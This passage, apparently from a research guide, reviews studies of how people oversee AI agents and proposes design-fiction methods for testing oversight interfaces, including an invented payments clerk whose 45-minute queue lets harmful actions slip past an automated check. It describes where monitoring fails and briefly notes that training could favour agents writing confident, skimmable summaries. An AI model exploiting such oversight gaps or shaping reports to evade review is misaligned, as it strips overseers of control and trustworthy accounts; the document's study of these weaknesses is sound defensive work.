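Long use also changes where oversight happens. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025, 12 of them from the researchers' own company. The developers described four kinds of oversight work: setting limits before the agent starts, planning the task with it, watching it run and reviewing the result. They rarely watched it run, perhaps because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly.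 Someone who tests only the final approval screen would miss the limit-setting and planning, when a developer may already have decided what the agent can delete.

When reviewing results, the developers used four shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed for anything odd, and trusted the agent in areas they didn't know. These shortcuts save time, and Dhanorkar and colleagues regard them as necessary adaptations. But the silent defects in the programming study show how relying on tests can fail. Developers also said they struggled to understand code they hadn't written, and one spent "quite a bit of time" changing a font size.

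### Skill loss

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a version of this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial processes. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves a human operator to step in when something goes wrong. But operators maintain their skills and understanding of the process by doing the routine work. As the automation improves, they get less practice and become less prepared to step in.

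In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this argument to AI agents. They argue that an overseer needs knowledge of the work, sustained attention and a habit of questioning what they see. People who delegate to agents use these abilities less, so they get worse at overseeing agents the longer they do it. The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers train and evaluate AI systems partly on users' reactions, so if tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour agents that write confident, easily skimmed summaries. Later reviews would then be even shallower.

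Mitchell and colleagues argue from other people's research and present no new data. They cite studies that link prolonged use of automation to weaker skills and less critical thinking, and one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. These findings make skill loss plausible, but writing an essay with AI differs from checking an agent's payments. The paper describes no study that followed the same overseers for months and counted the errors they caught. The feedback loop is also an inference, which Mitchell and colleagues label "potential".

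Some direct evidence supports the premise that knowing the work helps people catch errors. In the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If knowing the work does help, people who lose that knowledge should miss more errors. But the study compared people with different levels of skill and did not track anyone losing a skill over time.

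Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts while the user tries to keep up, and that agents are improving too fast for people to adjust. This explains why adapting may be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. The improvement in the second round of the programming study suggests that overseers can learn when someone shows them their mistakes, though in ordinary work they can't learn from mistakes that nobody notices.

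To test for skill loss, a company could randomly assign half its clerks to process some payments by hand each week while the other half only supervised the agent. It could plant similar errors for both groups at the start and after a year. It should plant them when clerks are rested, such as after a weekend, so that tiredness isn't mistaken for lost skill. Mitchell and colleagues already recommend unassisted practice and planted errors as safeguards, so a company that followed their advice would have most of what it needed for the trial.

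### Duties, managers and the power to intervene

A skilled and alert overseer can still fail if the employer has arranged the job badly. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) draws on four conditions for effective oversight proposed by Sterz and colleagues. The overseer must have the power to change what happens, know enough to recognise a problem, be in control of their own actions (for example, not exhausted) and intend to do the job properly. A good interface can supply information and a button, but it has less influence over whether the overseer is exhausted or whether pressing the button damages their career.

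Faas and colleagues held workshops with 12 people who had graded students' work. Participants had 20 minutes to oversee an AI's grading of two exercises, with 41 answers to each, and later designed a better interface on paper. Most began by regrading every answer themselves, which they found frustrating and couldn't finish in time. One blamed the layout, which resembled the exams they used to mark. Participants were also unsure who was responsible for the grades. One felt guilty about removing points that the AI had wrongly awarded, because the student would otherwise have kept them. A clerk might feel the same about holding up a small supplier's payment, even with good reason.

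Two of the four groups responded by omitting the accept-or-reject decision for individual tests from their designs. This is a warning about approval prompts, because a button beside every item implies that the overseer should judge each one, even when the employer wants them to look for patterns.

The exercise used only printed sheets, but confusion about the role appeared within 20 minutes. No student was waiting for a grade, though, so the exercise couldn't show how people behave when a mistake may have consequences for them.

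Conflicting duties are common because the person supervising an agent is often also using it for their own work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the overseer not be someone who benefits when the agent's work is approved, and that employers drop targets that reward volume. They give reasons but no measurements. A simple trial could give all participants the same prompts to review and also give half the participants a report to finish by noon.

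There is even less evidence about how pressure from managers affects oversight. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues admitted to being "more mindless" when rushing, but none of these studies measured the effect of a manager who could promote or dismiss the overseer. Researchers could pay one group for speed and another for errors caught. A bonus would reproduce only part of the pressure, though, because a clerk also has to think about next year's appraisal.

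Overseers can lack power because their input barely reaches the system or because they would be held responsible for the consequences of intervening. The tutors' feedback had almost no way of reaching the assistant, which anyone could have discovered by tracing what happened to the feedback. The clerk's stop button may work perfectly and still go unused if the clerk would have to answer for the late payments. Finding that problem requires looking at how the company treats people who stop things.

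### What can be tested now

The table sorts these failures by the condition that produces them. It separates failures a company could test for today, given enough time and money, from those that depend on a workplace that doesn't exist yet.

| Condition | Possible failure | Evidence so far | What could be tested today | What needs a future workplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Attention falls and checks become superficial | One-session trials, and a hint from Dissanayake and colleagues | Nearly all of it, by planting errors over a full working day | Very little |
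| Months of use | Interest and care fade | The tutors studied by Faas and colleagues, and self-reports in Salerno and colleagues | Errors caught over a year, where staff already supervise agents | Years with an agent that almost never fails |
| Skill loss | The overseer no longer recognises an error | Argued by Mitchell and colleagues, but not measured in overseers | Decline in people who once did the work by hand | Staff who have never done the work by hand |
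| Conflicting duties | The overseer approves actions to finish other work | Argued by Mitchell and colleagues | The effect of a second task with a deadline | Jobs that combine duties no one holds together now |
| Pressure from managers | The overseer avoids justified refusals | Reports of rushing | Speed bonuses, and comparisons between existing teams | Managers whose own targets assume that the agent never stops |
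| Unclear responsibility | The overseer redoes the work or leaves it to someone else | The graders studied by Faas and colleagues | Role confusion, in an afternoon | Disputes between companies whose agents deal with each other under new rules |
| Lack of power | Refusals change nothing, so the overseer stops trying | The tutors studied by Faas and colleagues | Whether refusals reach the system and change it | A company that can no longer operate without the agent |

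Most rows include something a company could test now, and writing a story instead would be a mistake. A limited budget may still justify starting with design fiction because it is cheaper, but a later trial could replace its findings.

Extra funding can't provide what the last column requires. One example is the company in 2029 that has cut its accounts team from nine people to one. If today's clerk stops the agent, eight colleagues can pay the urgent invoices by hand. The clerk in 2029 may never have matched an invoice to an order and has no accounts colleagues to ask. The same stop button would then halt all payments, and the clerk might hesitate to press it for reasons that no current user has. Asking today's clerks to imagine that their colleagues have gone would already be inventing a story, and researchers would do better to work out its details deliberately.

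The case for design fiction is strongest for these failures. Before relying on it, a team should look for a close equivalent that already exists, such as a night shift with one operator or a department that automated early. If there is none, a story about the 2029 clerk and screen could bring out the clerk's reluctance to press stop. The company would then still have time to decide to keep a second clerk.

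## Building a diegetic prototype of an oversight interface

Neither the clerk of 2029 nor the clerk's screen exists yet, so a team has to invent both in enough detail to learn something about the stop button. Published design fictions offer useful techniques, but their makers mostly wanted to start a discussion. A team testing an interface needs stricter rules about what it may invent and in what order.

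### The claim and the limits on invention

The team starts by writing down the oversight claim it wants to test, in the form "the overseer will notice X and can stop it". For the payments agent, the claim might be that the clerk will notice when the agent changes a supplier's bank details without good reason, and can stop the next payment to that supplier. Either half can fail on its own, since the clerk may miss the change or may spot it after the money has gone. "The clerk will have meaningful control" is too vague to use, because no scene could show it to be false.

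Most design fictions start more loosely. In *The Little Book of Design Fiction for the Internet of Things*, Coulton, Lindley and Cooper (2018) suggest beginning with a "what if?" question. They built one of their fictions around the question of what the world would be like if everyone owned a smart kettle called Polly. That question has no wrong answer, whereas an oversight claim can turn out to be false. The claim also gives the team a reason to cut any scene that has no bearing on it.

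Next, the team chooses the story's date, workplace and staffing, and decides what the AI can do. The date determines which laws apply. For example, the EU's postponed oversight duties will have taken effect by 2029, so a high-risk system in a story set that year should already comply with them.

Designers can easily leave the overseer's background vague, but the same screen could work for one overseer and fail another. In their study of graders, Faas and colleagues note that overseers are typically either experts in the work itself or specialists trained to detect AI failures. A former bookkeeper might know that the caterer never sends an invoice in August. A specialist who supervises agents in four departments wouldn't know that, but might recognise an agent that has started repeating itself.

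The team should also state how capable the AI is and how often it fails, and keep both consistent throughout the story. The designer of the gesture-controlled computer in *Minority Report* held that a convincing prototype must obey its own logic and the limits of real computers, and *Designing Futures From the Inside* (Burdick, 2019) repeats this rule. An agent that detects a forged contract one day shouldn't fall for a crude fake the next merely because the story needs a mistake, unless the team has evidence that real agents are this uneven.

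The third step is to list what the story may not change. Coulton and colleagues follow the rule that everything in a fictional world stays as it is today unless the makers indicate otherwise. An oversight exercise also needs a list of fixed details, copied from the real specification. It might record that the screen shows a supplier's new account number but not the old one, and that the stop button can't recall payments already sent. If a writer adds a "compare with last month" button to help a scene along, the team is no longer examining the same product.

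In one of the book's examples, designers built a consent screen for a smart door lock around the GDPR, the EU data protection law that was then about to take effect. The lock had five features, such as temporary access for guests and voice control, and each sent data to different places, so the screen let users switch features on and off and see how identifiable their data would make them. These designers fitted their design to an existing law, whereas Lindley and Coulton wrote a new law for *Game of Drones* that let their drones fly. Inventing a law suits a debate about drones, but in an oversight exercise it could remove an obstacle that the real overseer will face.

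Inventions also tend to require further inventions. Polly's owners could see every transfer of data the kettle made, so its designers invented a technical standard to enforce this disclosure. They then wondered why a large company would adopt the standard, and invented a government regulator that rated products partly on privacy. Coulton and colleagues value this process because each part makes the others more believable. Testers should also be wary of it, because the kettle's openness depends on a regulator that doesn't exist. If the clerk's screen has a button marked "send to second reviewer", the team should ask whether anyone would be employed to do that review at half past seven in the morning.

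### Workload first, then an ordinary day

The team should calculate the overseer's workload before writing any scenes, because a writer can easily give a character as much time as the scene needs. The basic figures are the number of items the overseer must judge, how many of them are harmful, and the minutes available.

Inventing the records behind the prototype also helps. Coulton, Lindley and colleagues describe in *Design Fiction as World Building* how the makers of *Game of Drones* drafted flight data for their imaginary trial and assigned each set to an invented pilot. They left the data out of the published fiction, but drafting it made them ask whether there would be less enforcement on Sundays and whether some pilots would prefer short, frequent flights. Similarly, a team that fills a spreadsheet with one night's alerts may realise that its average number of alerts per night hides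 a much heavier load at the end of the month.

The team should write the overseer's day only after this, beginning with an ordinary day. In Core77's *The Future Mundane*, the designer Nick Foster recommends designing for the people who would be extras in a film, placing new technology among old possessions, and letting some of it work badly. His example from *Minority Report* is a cereal box with a cartoon that won't stop singing, so the hero throws it across the room. The clerk's equivalent might be an old invoicing system that logs them out every ten minutes.

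Foster's main concern is credibility, but in an oversight exercise an ordinary day also establishes what the overseer has come to expect. A story that opens with a fraud puts readers on alert, whereas the clerk meets the fraud after weeks of false alarms.

Real overseers are the best source of detail for the prototype. The tutors whom Faas and colleagues followed for three months developed habits that a designer would be unlikely to specify. One worked around a form that allowed only two answers by passing some decisions to the teaching assistants. Tutors shared odd conversations through private channels before the interface let them do so. When the team added a way to message students, one tutor used it to send corrections to the AI.

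Practitioners disagree about how much story such a day needs. Coulton and colleagues argue in the world-building paper that design fiction doesn't have to involve storytelling. The makers draw a map of a world, and a narrative is just one path across it. Burdick replies that makers who only draw the map miss what people would do with the technology. She and the writer Janet Sarbanes created Trina, an underemployed literary scholar who lives in a desert and does piecework for a security research firm through implants in her eyes, ears and fingers. Burdick found that she could design a nearly perfect reading tool for Trina, but that economic and social pressures would still determine whether Trina could use it. This is one maker's account of her own work, but the same point applies to the clerk's stop button.

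Foster distinguishes a story, which is a sequence of events, from a plot, which needs heroes and something extraordinary. An oversight exercise needs the sequence because the overseer's attention and time are used up in a particular order, but it can do without the plot at first. Once the ordinary day is coherent, the team can insert one harmful action and leave everything else unchanged.

### What each artefact exposes

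Coulton and colleagues call each artefact an "entry point" to the fictional world. Some artefacts, such as a new law or an advertisement, show that world from a distance, and others, such as a single screen, show it up close. They must all be consistent with one another. An oversight exercise always needs the screen, but the documents around it can reveal problems that the screen can't. The table compares five artefacts by what such documents normally record. It can help with choosing among them, but nobody has tested which one reveals the most problems.

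| Artefact | What its writer has to decide | What it can expose | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | Wording, order, buttons and what happens if nobody acts | Missing information, and choices the overseer can't make in time | Everything before and after the decision |
| Shift handover note | What one overseer would tell the next | Shortcuts, and alerts that people have learned to ignore | Problems the overseer hasn't noticed |
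| Training manual | What the employer officially expects | Duties that the screen or the workload makes impossible | What people actually do |
| Performance review | What the employer counts and rewards | Reasons to avoid refusing an action or pressing stop | Whether individual decisions were right |
| Incident report | Who knew what, and which records survive | Missing records and unclear responsibility | The many days when the same warning meant nothing |

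The training manual and the handover note work well as a pair. The manual might require the clerk to phone every supplier whose bank details change, while the note lists the suppliers nobody bothers to phone. The team can then ask what made the official procedure unworkable.

An incident report is probably the artefact to write last, although it is the most tempting. The writer works backwards from a disaster, which makes the crucial warning look obvious. But the writer also has to explain how investigators reconstructed events, and may discover that the proposed system never records what was on the overseer's screen.

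### Text, video and clickable screens

A prototype can look rough and still contain realistic data, though people often describe both qualities with a single label, "low fidelity" or "high fidelity". For oversight, the data usually matters more. Sixty plausible payments in a plain grey list give people a chance to overlook the bad one, which three payments would not, however polished the screen.

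Written text is easy to produce and can convey what the overseer is thinking. But a sentence such as "the account number had changed" alerts the reader to a detail the clerk might have missed. Text is therefore better for exploring why someone who has noticed a problem might still not act than for testing whether they would notice it.

Video has a similar weakness, because the filmmaker chooses what viewers look at, but it does show time passing and people interrupting one another. Making a video also forces decisions. To make the *Game of Drones* video, the team had to ask how a pilot with only a forward-facing camera would avoid obstacles. For a later fiction about a phone attachment that detects emotions, they drew a comic strip instead, and had to work out how a user would set up a sensor for blushing. Coulton and colleagues suspect that a comic makes people think harder than a video,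 which they can watch passively. This is an impression from their own practice, and they didn't measure it.

A clickable screen is the best medium for the first half of an oversight claim because the viewer has to find the problem unaided. Burdick built working versions of some of Trina's software and could then see what Trina would see. *Experiencing the Future Mundane* (2024) similarly argues for props that include working software, because people can use them to carry out everyday actions in the imagined world and judge it on that basis. Near Future Laboratory, which sells such work, now builds small functioning AI prototypes and surrounds them with invented receipts, newspaper clippings and similar objects.

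Clickable screens also take less work to make than they used to. Faas and colleagues used Claude Code to help build the new features for their tutors' interface. Writing enough believable items to fill the screen may now take more work than building it. A team that has written those items and planted some bad ones already has most of the material for a seeded-error trial.

Realistic artefacts need a label on the artefact itself that identifies them as fiction. After the emotion-detecting attachment appeared online, a documentary maker e-mailed to ask about featuring the technology. Someone could just as easily forward a screenshot of the clerk's queue without its explanation, and others in the company could mistake it for the agreed design.

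### A record of the assumptions

The final step, which runs alongside all the others, is to record where each assumption came from and which findings would no longer hold if it were wrong. The team should also keep the versions it rejects.

For *Generative AI and News Consumption*, Kiskola, Rydenfelt and colleagues (2025) held two workshops with researchers to imagine AI-driven news apps. The first author drew 20 design concepts from the results, then spent a week adding 23 more and turned the collection into 12 fictions, each combining a picture of an app with a very short story. The team kept six and revised them, favouring ideas that had come up repeatedly and aiming to be "somewhat provocative". Outside experts then examined the fictions' assumptions about technology, people and society.

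Kiskola and colleagues' documentation shows that one person working alone produced more than half of the 43 concepts, and that the selection favoured provocative ones. Neither is a fault in a project meant to stimulate debate, but in an oversight exercise both would affect how much weight a manager should give the results.

### "What could Idy do?"

In *Imagining Design Workflows in Agentic AI Futures*, Wadinambiarachchi, Waycott and colleagues (2025) used a design fiction to ask designers how they would want to work with an AI agent. This subject is close to oversight, and the paper describes the study's materials in unusual detail.

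The story takes place at a software firm called Theta Tech, which is designing a hiking app for a tourism bureau. Its designers use a platform called I-space with a built-in agent, Idy. Ollie leads the project, Sandra can never find the pictures she has saved, and Dave is a junior designer who likes to sketch. Their problems are ordinary. Sandra has an idea while cooking breakfast but has no free hand to write it down, and the client forgets to save the links to some designs he likes.

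The researchers divided the story among 21 cards. Some only supplied background. Others had an illustrated scene on the front and a question on the back, such as "What could Idy do?" A third type also had a flap that hid the researchers' own suggestion. Participants answered the question before lifting the flap and criticising the suggestion, so it couldn't shape their first answer. Three pilot sessions with graduate students helped the team decide which questions to keep and shorten the story to fit an hour.

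Ten people in the UK took part individually, six in person and four online. They thought aloud as they went through the cards, then filled in a worksheet. Sessions lasted 54 minutes on average. The paper calls the participants professional designers, but seven of the ten had research job titles.

Participants imagined five roles for an agent: coordinating work, looking after resources, keeping designers on track, offering another point of view and prompting new ideas. They were happy to delegate filing and other routine tasks but wanted to keep creative decisions. In response to the suggestion on the breakfast card's flap that Idy could turn Sandra's spoken idea into images before the meeting, one participant objected, "I would want to be in control." Many also didn't want clients to have the same access to the agent as designers.

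Card 20 comes closest to an oversight failure. Dave is tired and decides to take a break, and Idy locks the team out of I-space for a day to give them some distance from their ideas. The researchers exaggerated on purpose to make participants think about how disruptive this would be in their own work. One participant said that such an agent should only make suggestions. Another would welcome Idy's interventions while playing with ideas, but not when working under pressure towards a specific goal. This second preference would be difficult to meet, because the agent would need to know which situation the designer was in.

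A participant suggested that Idy might deliberately misfile some of Sandra's pictures, because unexpected combinations could inspire her. The paper presents this as a possible way to keep designers cautious and reduce their reliance on AI, which resembles planting errors to keep an overseer alert. On this point the paper's interpretation goes further than its evidence, since the participant was talking about inspiration.

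The study shows what these people wanted from an agent, as intended, but it can't show whether they would have supervised one well. No card gave them a pile of Idy's work to check, and several asked them to imagine the interface rather than use it. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't test any of the solutions they propose.

A team could adapt card 20 by starting from the claim that Dave will notice Idy is about to lock the workspace and can stop it. The team would then have to draw the warning, decide how long it stays on screen, and say whether Dave or only Ollie can override the lock. Placing the warning among the day's other notifications would make it possible to miss. The hidden flap would still be useful because participants could describe what they expect to go wrong before seeing the team's idea.

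### An invented example: sixty items before eight o'clock

Everything in this example is invented except the 89% figure, which is the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's automated check blocked in its trial.

By 2029, a food wholesaler has one accounts clerk and a group of agents that work overnight. The agents match invoices, answer suppliers' e-mails, update records and prepare payments. They take 6,000 actions a night, of which 3 are harmful. An automated check stops 89% of the harmful actions and holds 60 items in all for the clerk, who starts at 7:15 and must finish by 8:00, when the payment file goes to the bank. Under the specification, the clerk can release items one at a time or in groups, and must give a reason for each refusal. The company's oversight claim is that the clerk will notice any harmful action and can stop it before the file goes.

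The arithmetic takes a few minutes:

- Time per item: 45 minutes ÷ 60 items = 45 seconds.
- Harmful items in the queue: 3 × 0.89 = 2.67 a night. As a share of the queue, 2.67 ÷ 60 is about 4%, so roughly 57 of the 60 items are false alarms.
- Harmful actions that never reach the screen: 3 × 0.11 = 0.33 a night. That is one every three nights, or about 120 a year.

The claim is therefore false, and no one needs to write the story to find that out. The clerk can't notice an action that the check has passed, however good the screen is. The company could still make the narrower claim that the clerk will notice a harmful action that the check has held.

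By the same figures, the clerk has little time and little room for error. If each harmful item takes five minutes, the clerk has about 33 seconds for each of the others. If the clerk releases more than about one in eight of the harmful items in the queue, more harmful items will get past the clerk than past the check.

The team's record of assumptions might begin like this:

| Assumption | Where it comes from | If it is wrong |
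|---|---|---|
| The check stops 89% of harmful actions | A trial with coding commands, not payments | At 80%, 0.6 harmful actions a night bypass the clerk; at 99%, 0.03 do |
| Exactly 3 actions a night are harmful | Invented | Every count of harmful actions changes |
| The check holds 60 items | Invented; implies that it holds about 1% of harmless actions | At 120 items, the clerk has 22.5 seconds for each |
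| The clerk has 45 minutes | Invented start time and bank deadline | A later deadline gives more time per item |
| Suppliers' offices open at 9:00 | Invented, but easy to check | The clerk may be able to phone before the deadline |

The first artefact is an extract from the clerk's screen. The clerk has kept exactly to 45 seconds an item.

> Item 41 of 60. Time 07:45. Payment file closes 08:00.
>
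> Action: change bank account for Harrow Cold Storage
>
> Reason for hold: new account details
>
> Agent's note: supplier confirmed the change by e-mail
>
> Payment affected: £9,300, today
>
> RELEASE / REFUSE (reason required)
>
> Undecided items move to tomorrow's queue.

The agent's own note is the only evidence that Harrow agreed to the change, and Anthropic withholds this kind of explanation from its automated check. The clerk could phone Harrow, but its office is closed until 9:00, so no amount of extra review time before 8:00 would let the clerk confirm the new account. The time calculation alone would not have revealed this problem, because it is based on the assumption that the clerk can settle every item by looking harder.

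The last line of the screen exposed a gap in the specification. Nobody had decided what should happen to items the clerk doesn't reach, and the writer couldn't finish the screen without choosing a rule. Given that rule, the backlog can be worked out by arithmetic. A clerk who spends a full minute on each item will finish 45 and leave 15 each morning, so 75 items will be waiting after five mornings. The story deserves credit only for raising the question.

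The second artefact is a handover note, which the clerk leaves for a temporary worker before going on holiday.

> You'll normally get two bad ones, mostly bank details. Once you've found them, tick the rest and release it as a group, or you'll miss the 8:00 file. Harrow always gets held and it's always fine. If you refuse anything, put "duplicate" as the reason. The other reasons open a ticket and then somebody rings you.

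Reading the note beside the screen would lead the temporary worker to release the Harrow change without a second look. The note also means the company's records will contain false reasons for refusals, which could mislead anyone who later uses them to improve the check. Neither problem follows from the workload figures, although the figures explain why the clerk might look for shortcuts.

The advice about "two bad ones" does the most damage, and it takes both the story and the arithmetic to show why. If three actions a night are harmful and the check stops each with a probability of 89%, all three will be in the queue on about 70% of nights (0.89³). On those nights, a clerk who recognises the first two and releases the rest unread will let the third through. That adds about 0.7 harmful actions a night, twice as many as the check misses. Because the clerk stops looking after two, they never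 find a third, and the note continues to seem accurate.

A later test would need to show whether a real clerk would work this way. In the meantime, the company could have someone else check a sample of the group releases each week, which would show whether the queue usually contains a third.

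## Running sessions with overseers

Whoever wrote the handover note had to guess which shortcuts a clerk would take. Working clerks could correct those guesses, but asking them what they expect of an oversight screen may reveal little, because people seldom put their most basic expectations into words. *Design Fiction as Breaching Experiment* (Crabtree, Lodge and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes building a familiar scene, breaking one of the expectations behind it and watching how people respond.

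### Breaking an expectation to find it

The sociologist Harold Garfinkel devised breaching experiments to study expectations that people rely on without noticing. In one, students asked acquaintances to clarify remarks that were already clear. When a woman mentioned that she'd had a flat tyre, the student asked what she meant, and she answered with hostility that "a flat tyre is a flat tyre". Twenty-three students reported 25 such conversations, all with similar results. The acquaintances' irritation showed that ordinary talk depends on each person filling in what the other leaves out, and that people treat a refusal to do so as bad behaviour.

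A breach doesn't have to upset anyone. Garfinkel also had 67 students offer shops much less than the asking price. Many learned to their surprise that they could bargain, and planned to do it again. Crabtree and colleagues use such cases to argue that breaches are meant to expose expectations and only occasionally cause distress. The shop exercise is the closer parallel to oversight, because the students had been obeying a rule that nobody enforced. A clerk who has never refused a director's expense claim may likewise assume that refusing isn't allowed.

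### The caravan

Crabtree and colleagues applied the idea to watching television in *Experiencing the Future Mundane*. They fitted a small caravan with a sofa, a bookshelf, a television and several connected devices, including a fan, coloured lights and a camera on a robotic arm. A voice resembling HAL 9000, the computer in *2001*, told visitors that an AI would use data about them to personalise a short drama. The project created the breach by showing people what such technology normally hides. Lights signalled when devices were sending data, and a small printer produced a receipt listing what the system had supposedly collected and how it had used it. No AI was involved, and researchers sat outside, watched and listened, and chose the effects by hand.

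The team parked near cafés at a media centre in Salford and a digital festival in Bath in 2023, and interviewed 50 visitors for about 15 minutes each. Visitors regarded data collection as an unavoidable part of life, but the vast majority were not inclined to have this system at home. They wanted to see what the AI had concluded about them, to permit each source of data separately, and to have a "kill switch". One visitor would accept the AI "as long as it's under my control all the time". Crabtree and colleagues also list human oversight by trusted parties among the conditions for adoption, though they say it is unclear what this would involve.

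Everyone interviewed had been in the caravan, so the study can't show how much the caravan influenced their answers. People might well ask for a kill switch in any conversation about AI in their living room.

For oversight, what visitors did is arguably more useful than what they said afterwards. Crabtree and colleagues print an illustrative transcript assembled from three audiences. The voice announces that it infers consent to facial profiling from the visitors' "generally agreeable features". One visitor says no, another says yes, and the voice carries on. Later it tells them to hold their thumbs up if they want to *withdraw* consent, and they have to ask each other what it said. One visitor said in an interview that the AI should get approval before carrying out any decision, but in the caravan the approval process was confused and the last person to speak settled the matter. The interviews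 alone would not have shown this. However, the setting was playful and the voice was partly a joke, so the transcript is weak evidence of how often people consent by accident.

### A breach in an oversight screen

Suppose the accounts clerk of 2029 sees the agents paying a batch of invoices twice and presses stop. The screen replies:

> Stop request sent to your manager. Agents will continue until it is approved.

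This breaks the expectations that a stop button works at once and that the person pressing it has the authority to do so. The clerk's response over the next minute is the interesting part. The clerk might ring the manager, refuse the payments one by one, call the bank or wait. A clerk who finds the message normal also reveals that they already thought of stopping the agents as a decision for someone more senior.

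A session could include a quieter breach, modeled on the caravan's receipt. At the end of the shift, the clerk's screen could show "Released: 57 items. Opened: 21." Nothing has malfunctioned, but the clerk's reaction may show whether they thought releasing an item meant vouching for it.

A deliberate breach conflicts with the rule that the story must not change the real specification. The simplest solution is to run the faithful version first and keep the two versions' findings separate. If a clerk gets stuck at an approval step that the team invented, that is evidence of what clerks expect of a stop button, not of a fault in the product. The team can then compare those expectations with what the real button does. If clerks expect that stopping the agents also recalls payments already sent, for instance, the team has found a problem with the product, because the specified button can't do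 that.

### Reading, acting and writing

Reading is the easiest format to run and compare, because everyone receives the same material. The story cards that Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues used with designers are a good model. But a reader has time to think and can describe a sensible response without carrying it out.

Acting out a design fiction forces people to deal with one another. In *Experiencing Utopia. A Positive Approach to Design Fiction* (Dörrenbächer, Laschke and colleagues, 2020), five participants invented a sustainable society and then acted it out. One invention was Hyperpipe, a network for sending physical goods between households. A participant playing a salesperson pitched it to the mayor of a small town. A couple then used it to send winter clothes to people who had asked for them, and started arguing about what they were willing to share.

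Afterwards, participants stood in front of a camera and assessed the technology in character. The mayor said that people enjoyed sharing but now rarely left their houses. The players made up the problems they raised, so these are only ideas to test, but the cheerful original proposal included none of them. Speaking in character might also let a clerk complain about a manager more freely, since the complaint would come from "the clerk of 2029".

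Participants don't need to be actors. *A Meat-Summer Night's Dream* (2025), a staged dinner about eating part-living flying robots, gave its six participants roles based on their real occupations, partly to reduce the pressure to perform. For the same reason, an accounts clerk who takes part in an oversight session should play an accounts clerk.

Acting out the use of a technology can make participants warm to it, which is a drawback for testers. In *Beyond Driving* (2026), participants who doubted that they would make good use of travel time in a self-driving vehicle became more positive as they acted out journeys. In a scenario about travelling to play sport, participants spontaneously began warm-up exercises. *Beyond Driving* cautions against taking this as acceptance of the technology. A clerk who becomes absorbed in the role may also cooperate with the agents more readily than at work.

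Writing the fiction together lets participants choose the problem. For *Hopeful Failure*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2026) ran two online workshops with ten Black Americans who already used AI writing tools. Different participants wrote the introduction, climax and resolution of each story, and each had eight minutes. The facilitator hid the introduction from the last writer, who saw only the climax.

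In one story, a girl called Sandy loses the watch that plans her day. She can't leave her room, because the watch also set the lock code, and she has to yell until maintenance staff arrive. In an equivalent story about the payments agents, the agents would also manage the company's staff logins. A fault that required the clerk to use the stop button could then also lock the clerk out of it.

Basoah and colleagues stress how often technology failed in these stories, even though they had asked for a world in harmony with AI. Their instructions partly explain this. For the climax, they asked for a problem beneath the harmonious surface and suggested that the AI had played a significant role in it. For the resolution, they asked how the characters solved the conflict, and in many stories the characters did so without the technology. A team working on oversight could replace the resolution with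 a scene set the morning after the problem, and ask what is in the records and who has to explain them.

Stories from the same workshop also resembled one another. Those from the first workshop featured a missing watch and a faulty assistant, while those from the second featured a centaur, a vampire and a robot cat. If five stories from one afternoon contain the same failure, the team shouldn't count it as five separate findings.

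### Disagreements that vanish

Working together can also conceal disagreement. In *I Beg to Differ*, Cheon, Sher and colleagues (2019) mixed students from different backgrounds, hoping for vigorous debate. Across five workshops of about two and a half hours each, 25 students wrote stories about a robot shared by their neighbourhood and modelled part of each story in Play-Doh. They then designed a robot together in pairs or threes. The students hardly ever argued openly, but Cheon and colleagues found what they call soft conflicts, which are muted disagreements about how to understand the task, what is feasible and what the modelling materials allow.

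Students settled practical differences by compromise. When one wanted a robot on wheels and another pointed out that it had to climb stairs, they gave it a wheeled body and several small helpers with legs. They tended to drop disagreements about values. One group disagreed about whether people should be free to beat a robot to vent their frustration, then stopped talking about it. Cheon and colleagues found that such disputes were not reflected in the final models.

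A clerk and a manager could agree on where to put the stop button without settling who is responsible for late payments. The finished design would make it look as though they had agreed on everything, so the team needs a record of the conversation that produced it.

### Who should take part

Cheon and colleagues suspect that their open-ended task made students reluctant to criticise one another's imagination, and suggest recruiting people with a more immediate stake. For an oversight interface, that means working overseers, their managers and the people affected by the decisions. For example, if the interface oversees payments, an accounts clerk knows which warnings everyone ignores, and the clerk's manager strongly influences what happens to anyone who halts the payment run. A small supplier can say whether a payment held until tomorrow is a nuisance or means missing its own payroll.

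When only designers attend, the session loses much of its value. Designers know what every button is for, so they are unlikely to be confused by one, and they may start improving the drawing instead of reporting problems. They also tend to share the assumptions that shaped the screen. Dörrenbächer and colleagues complain more generally that design fiction often turns potential users into passive spectators of a designer's warnings. These are good reasons to invite overseers, although none of these studies ran the same session with and without them.

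It is less clear whether clerks and managers should attend the same session. In *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) mixed 13 managers and 10 workers in six workshops about AI "clones" that would attend meetings and make decisions in managers' place. Both groups worried about accountability and about becoming replaceable, which separate sessions might not have revealed. But the participants came from industries ranging from healthcare to manufacturing, so most were probably not in a workshop with their own boss. A clerk who is in a session with the manager who appraises them has good reason not to mention releasing items unread.

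It is safer to start with the clerks alone and show managers an anonymised account later. *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (2026) describes a similar order, in which two workshops for members of the public, such as priests, journalists and retirees, came before a third for officials, AI experts, industry and charities. In a company with three clerks, removing names won't hide who said what, so the team should also recruit clerks from other firms.

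### A two-hour session

The plan below is for three to five clerks. Its length comes from Hu and colleagues, and its eight-minute writing turns come from Basoah and colleagues. The clerks do the oversight work before they discuss it, as graders did in workshops held by Faas and colleagues. Nobody has tested this combination, so the team should try it on a colleague first.

| Minutes | What happens | Why |
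|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | The facilitator explains that the system is fictional, what the team will record and who will see it | Consent |
| 10–30 | Each clerk works alone through 26 items at 45 seconds each, one or two of them harmful | To experience an ordinary shift on the faithful version |
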